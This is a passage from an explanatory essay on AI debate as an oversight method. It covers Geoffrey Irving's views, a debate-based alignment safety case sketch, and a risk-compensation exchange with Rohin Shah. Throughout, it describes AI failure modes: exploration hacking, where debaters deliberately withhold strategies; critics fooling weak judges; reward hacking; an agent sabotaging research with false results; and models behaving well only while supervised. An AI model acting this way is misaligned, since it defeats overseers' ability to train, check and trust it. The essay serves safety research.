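People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Irving told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that current models manage only a couple of turns before their reasoning breaks down. A superintelligent debater would not have this problem, so Irving concludes that experiments have not yet reached the conditions that matter. Irving gave no figures, and the number of turns may rise quickly as models improve, but the published results are consistent with this claim. Judges mostly did as well after one round as after several, and where replies did help, as with DeepMind's weakened judge, the benefit came from a single rebuttal.

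Small gains in reliability can greatly change the outcome of a long debate. In the adding game described earlier, raising Bob's accuracy per round from 90% to 99% raises his chance of getting through sixty rounds from 0.2% to 55%. Debate could therefore look useless with one generation of models and work with the next. Some dishonest tactics may also appear only in stronger models, since a model that can't follow an argument beyond two turns is unlikely to learn that a hundred-step argument with a hidden flaw can win. Judge hacking in today's models, however, is a real warning about future systems, because a stronger critic would presumably be better at fooling a weak judge.

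DeepMind's safety team answers worries of this kind by arguing that if capabilities grow without sudden jumps, researchers can repeat their tests on each new generation and notice when the results change. Irving worries that supervision could break down even if capabilities grow smoothly. Nearly all the evidence of good behaviour so far comes from models whose work people can still check.

Irving compares this to Go. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that beat that opponent but lose badly to a stronger one. Its win rate in training keeps rising while its play gets worse. A model that trains against a human judge could fail in the same way once it is more capable than the judge. Researchers who follow the continuity argument can look for early signs of this by checking whether the judge's errors on tasks with known answers increase as the gap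 in ability widens. But they would have to extrapolate from those tasks to the ones they care about.

Another reply is to design a small experiment around one obstacle that theorists expect stronger systems to face. Irving plans to use such experiments alongside mathematical models of superintelligent systems. AI companies, by contrast, mostly study their most advanced models. DeepMind's weakened judge was a step toward such experiments, because it was in roughly the position of a person supervising a much more capable system.

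To test for obfuscated arguments, an experimenter would need claims whose truth neither debater can work out. One way to make them, borrowed from cryptography, is to multiply two very large prime numbers and show the debaters only the product. A claim such as "the smaller factor ends in 7" is either true or false, but no debater could find out which in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from such claims with one false step, and a judge program given the factors could check any single claim. The debaters would not need to be superhuman, because the difficulty would come from factoring the product.

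These experiments cover only obstacles somebody has already predicted. Barnes and Christiano's team let debaters try to break the rules, and learned from this how easily people could create obfuscated arguments. Experiments without a particular obstacle in mind are therefore still useful.

### Questions with an answer key

Researchers have tested debate mostly on mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about stories, where they can grade the answers. They want to use it on work that nobody can grade, such as the public policy report that Julian Michael described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The usual way to address this gap is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts can still grade the result.

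Sandwiching cannot test a task that even the experts cannot do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving wrote with Marie Buhl and two other colleagues, lists this among the weaknesses of the evidence it proposes. Human judges might be reliable in mathematics but unreliable in fields where nobody can check their judgments. In those fields, researchers can look for known biases but may miss others. Nobody has established how much bias debate training can tolerate.

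Scoring judges against an answer key can also make the less safe judge look better. Suppose one judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of debates. Debaters cannot exploit errors that follow no pattern, so honesty remains the best way to win. Another judge scores higher because it is wrong in only 2% of debates, but always because the debater defending the wrong answer quoted an impressive statistic. A model in training can learn to quote one every time, and the judge's error rate will then climb far above 2%.

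Fields where answers can't be checked may also need a different kind of reasoning. An experienced scientist may be right that a research plan is promising without being able to explain why step by step, and a debater with similar intuitions would struggle to defend them. False claims can get through if separate judges check separate steps, because the judges could miss a debater switching between two meanings of a word, as in the iceberg debate. A test on school mathematics is unlikely to reveal either problem.

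Some questions lie between the two groups. For example, two models could debate whether a new AI training method will work before anyone knows the answer, and the experimenters could then try the method to find out. Such experiments would be closer to the intended use than experiments with story questions, but they would leave out questions that never get an answer.

### Repairs that make a method look safe

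When DeepMind's critic began to win almost every debate, the researchers limited the length of its responses, and training became stable. A fix like this may remove the cause of a problem or only its most visible symptom. Irving cites the history of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, as a warning. AI companies have tried hard to eliminate reward hacking, but the models they release still do it.

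In 2024, a reader raised a harsher version of this worry with Rohin Shah in the comments on DeepMind's online summary of its experiments with prompted models. The reader expected that before such research produced a method that worked, it would produce one that convinced many people and then failed catastrophically. Officials might see several companies' safety teams studying debate and assume that experts thought it was enough. Companies might then trust their systems in unfamiliar situations, or put less effort into stricter measures. This would be a form of risk compensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer.

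Shah replied that the same argument would count against most safety work in any field, and that engineers had usually reduced risk overall while paying little attention to risk compensation. Shah doubted, for instance, that the people who introduced seat belts had thought much about it. Shah also thought the effect was weak in AI, because companies would hardly slow down if all work on building safe systems stopped.

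The reader agreed about the record in other fields but thought it didn't apply well to AI. Developers can build an AI system without understanding it, whereas people who can build a car generally understand how it can fail. One AI failure could be irreversible, and each generation of models has new abilities. The reader was also thinking more of manufacturers and regulators who relax once cars have seat belts than of drivers who speed up because they are wearing them.

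The two also disagreed about what debate might displace. Shah put the chance of a complete ban on advanced AI research below 5%, and thought it even less likely that developers would build powerful AI around specifications strict enough to guarantee safety. If neither alternative is realistic, work on debate displaces little. The reader believed that catastrophe was very likely without impressive international coordination, given the technical work that people could realistically finish in time. On that view, a partly successful method could do harm by making coordination seem less urgent. Shah considered this their main disagreement, and they did not resolve it.

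Neither side had evidence about how strong risk compensation is in AI. However, people on either side could accept the reader's suggestion to spend more effort on finding out how and when debate fails and less on raising its benchmark scores. This would favour work like the MATS project, which describes the critic's tricks in detail. Another participant proposed training AI systems to sabotage research in fields that resemble alignment, then checking whether debate and other safeguards could stop them. That experiment would test directly for the failure the reader feared.

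### Cases that nobody has tested

Tests can support strong conclusions about situations like the ones tested. If a system makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.1% (3 divided by the number of trials). That limit applies to real use only if real use resembles the trials and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

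At DeepMind in about 2022, Irving saw a small example of a model's good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task. The team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. They then trained it to write poetry too. It still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that stronger models may well generalise better, but thinks companies are relying on this too heavily.

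A safety case argues that a system will be safe in a particular use, and tries to cover situations that were not tested. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers AI research inside a company. A somewhat superhuman agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back the equivalent of a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research by reporting false results. Debate training is meant to keep its share of wrong actions below a known limit.

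Nobody can check all the agent's answers, so the argument relies on an imaginary procedure called M. M would work through every possible argument and counterargument about a question and have a judge rule on each line of reasoning. It would take far too long to run, but theorists may be able to prove that debate gives the same answers M would. The developer would then need several kinds of support for the whole argument.

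| What the developer must show | Support the argument needs |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium of the game | Proof |
| Training has levelled off | Measurement of the rewards, and a look at the outputs |
| Training settled on the intended equilibrium | Evidence that the models did not hold back, which nobody yet knows how to get |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Proof |
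| M's way of dividing up questions leads to the truth | Theoretical argument |
| Small errors do not change M's answers | Left blank |
| Human judges have no large systematic bias | Measurement in trial debates |
| AI judges faithfully imitate the human ones | Measurement of whether they are capable of deception |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, with checks that it works as planned |
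| The remaining errors cannot add up to sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

The two proofs cover things that experiments cannot establish. Nobody can run M to compare its answers with a debate's. The prover-estimator theorem, which appeared after the sketch, is an attempt at such a proof under the conditions described earlier. But no theorem can show whether a company's judges are biased or whether its training run has levelled off.

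The hardest thing to show is that training has reached the intended equilibrium. A model could deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The rewards would level off just as they would in successful training. One proposed check is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Irving and his co-authors do not think any current method can reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they expect to need new ways of looking inside the models.

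The final calculation shows why a low error rate may not be enough to keep the company safe. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per session and gets 0.1% of them wrong, an average of two bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one session is about 1 in 20,000. The company would be fairly safe if sabotage took ten bad actions, but not if it took one. Errors may also cluster. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 sessions could take 200 bad actions in the hundredth and still have an average error rate of 0.1%. In the sketch, the company therefore retrains the agent throughout its use and has a separate checking model debate each finished paper several times.

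Even if all the gaps were filled, the argument would apply only where a few mistakes are tolerable. Where a single action could be disastrous, retraining afterwards would be too late. Irving and his co-authors conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. A theorem can cover untested cases, but only where its assumptions hold, and checking those assumptions takes many of the same measurements an experimenter would want.

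### A portfolio built around theory

Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded, wants good reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains one. It criticises AI companies for using methods that work but give little insight into whether or when those methods will fail. It also thinks the companies have concentrated on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

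Resolution's slogan that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" comes from a discussion of automated research. AI systems can generate far more ideas than people can examine, and Resolution thinks proofs are a better filter for the promising ones. It says even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments. But it does not expect proofs to replace experiments, because its proofs will be about simplified models and testing a real system could always add confidence. It plans to build theories that explain experimental results and then test their predictions, so that a mistaken idea has to get past both proofs and experiments.

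Whether an experiment or a proof is more informative depends on the question. Li and colleagues proved that no change to the rules alone will let debate handle long, fragile arguments efficiently, which a thousand failed training runs would not have established. But DeepMind's researchers discovered in a few preliminary runs that their judge favored long critiques, and no proof about ideal judges would have revealed that.

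Irving prefers theory that stays close to experiments. One idea is a simple mathematical model of how companies train AI systems, in which a system first learns from human text and then repeatedly learns from text it has generated. Researchers would check whether the mathematical model reproduces strange effects that experimenters have already found. In one, a language model trained to like owls writes lists of numbers, and a second language model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. If the mathematical model reproduced such effects, researchers could use it to compare training methods before trying them at full scale.

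Resolution acknowledges that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced models. It also knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it is pursuing several. Irving thinks AI companies neglect theory because experiments have long served them well, and he concedes that the companies may turn out to be right.

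### Research by AI systems

AI systems can now do much of the work in both experiments and theory, though they may not save the same amount of effort in each. Resolution cites coding agents, which have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and the 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution considers the disproof a dramatic example of mathematical research by AI models.

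Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can reward a model for valid proofs without relying on anyone's judgement. Debate experiments also cost money to run, even though an AI agent can write the code in minutes. The training run cost about $250 in the MATS project and would cost far more with the largest models.

Computer-checked proofs have a further advantage if people do not fully trust the AI system doing the research. A program can check a proof no matter who wrote it, so people need only read the theorem's statement and decide whether it means what they want. An experiment gives an untrustworthy researcher more places to hide something, including the code, the choice of data and the choice of which results to report. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, but they have to pay for it again.

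Reading the statement is still a substantial job, however. A computer can confirm that prover-estimator debate rewards honesty when arguments are stable, but not that the arguments people care about are stable. Resolution suggests choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says current models are worse at this kind of judgement than the best human researchers. Irving hopes alignment needs fairly shallow mathematics built on the right definitions, which might take six months or a year to find. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, even fast automated work may come too late.

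Research that depends on judgement can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), which Irving helped to publish and described to 80,000 Hours, discusses this problem. Irving contrasts making AI systems safe with making them capable, where a mistake produces a weak model and researchers notice sooner or later. While DeepMind was developing its Go program, AlphaGo, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself, until a human player beat it easily. The team then found and fixed the problem.

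A mistake about alignment may produce a capable model that passes every test and misbehaves only when people can no longer supervise it. Suppose researchers make serious mistakes 20% of the time in both capabilities and alignment research. A mistake about capabilities wastes one generation of models, while one about alignment could let a model take control, leaving researchers no chance to try again. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on current models without learning when the results will stop applying.

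The safety case sketch proposes debate as a way to keep an AI research agent honest, but companies might also give such an agent research on debate. They would then depend on the agent's honesty to find out whether debate keeps it honest. Resolution is not confident that automated alignment research will succeed in time, even if the AI systems doing it have no hidden aims.

### Doubts about both routes

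Some researchers doubt that either proofs or experiments will be enough. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is the text of a 90-minute debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by predicting that today's institutions, or any much like them, cannot manage superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the choice between theory and experiments matters much less, because the organisations that would carry out either one cannot solve the problem.

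Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and later helped discover how easily people could obfuscate it, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Fixing reward hacking and building better graders should help with the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. This suggests using debate to keep those systems honest while they look for a better approach, which is a more modest goal than supervising superintelligence directly.

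Irving is more hopeful about alignment but thinks AI development should already have slowed. The methods that work may be more expensive than the ones that don't, and companies in a race will be reluctant to pay for them. Irving suggests that even a temporary pause might let them use methods that are two to ten times slower. Debate could be one of these, since half of the training in DeepMind's experiment went to a critic that the researchers then discarded.
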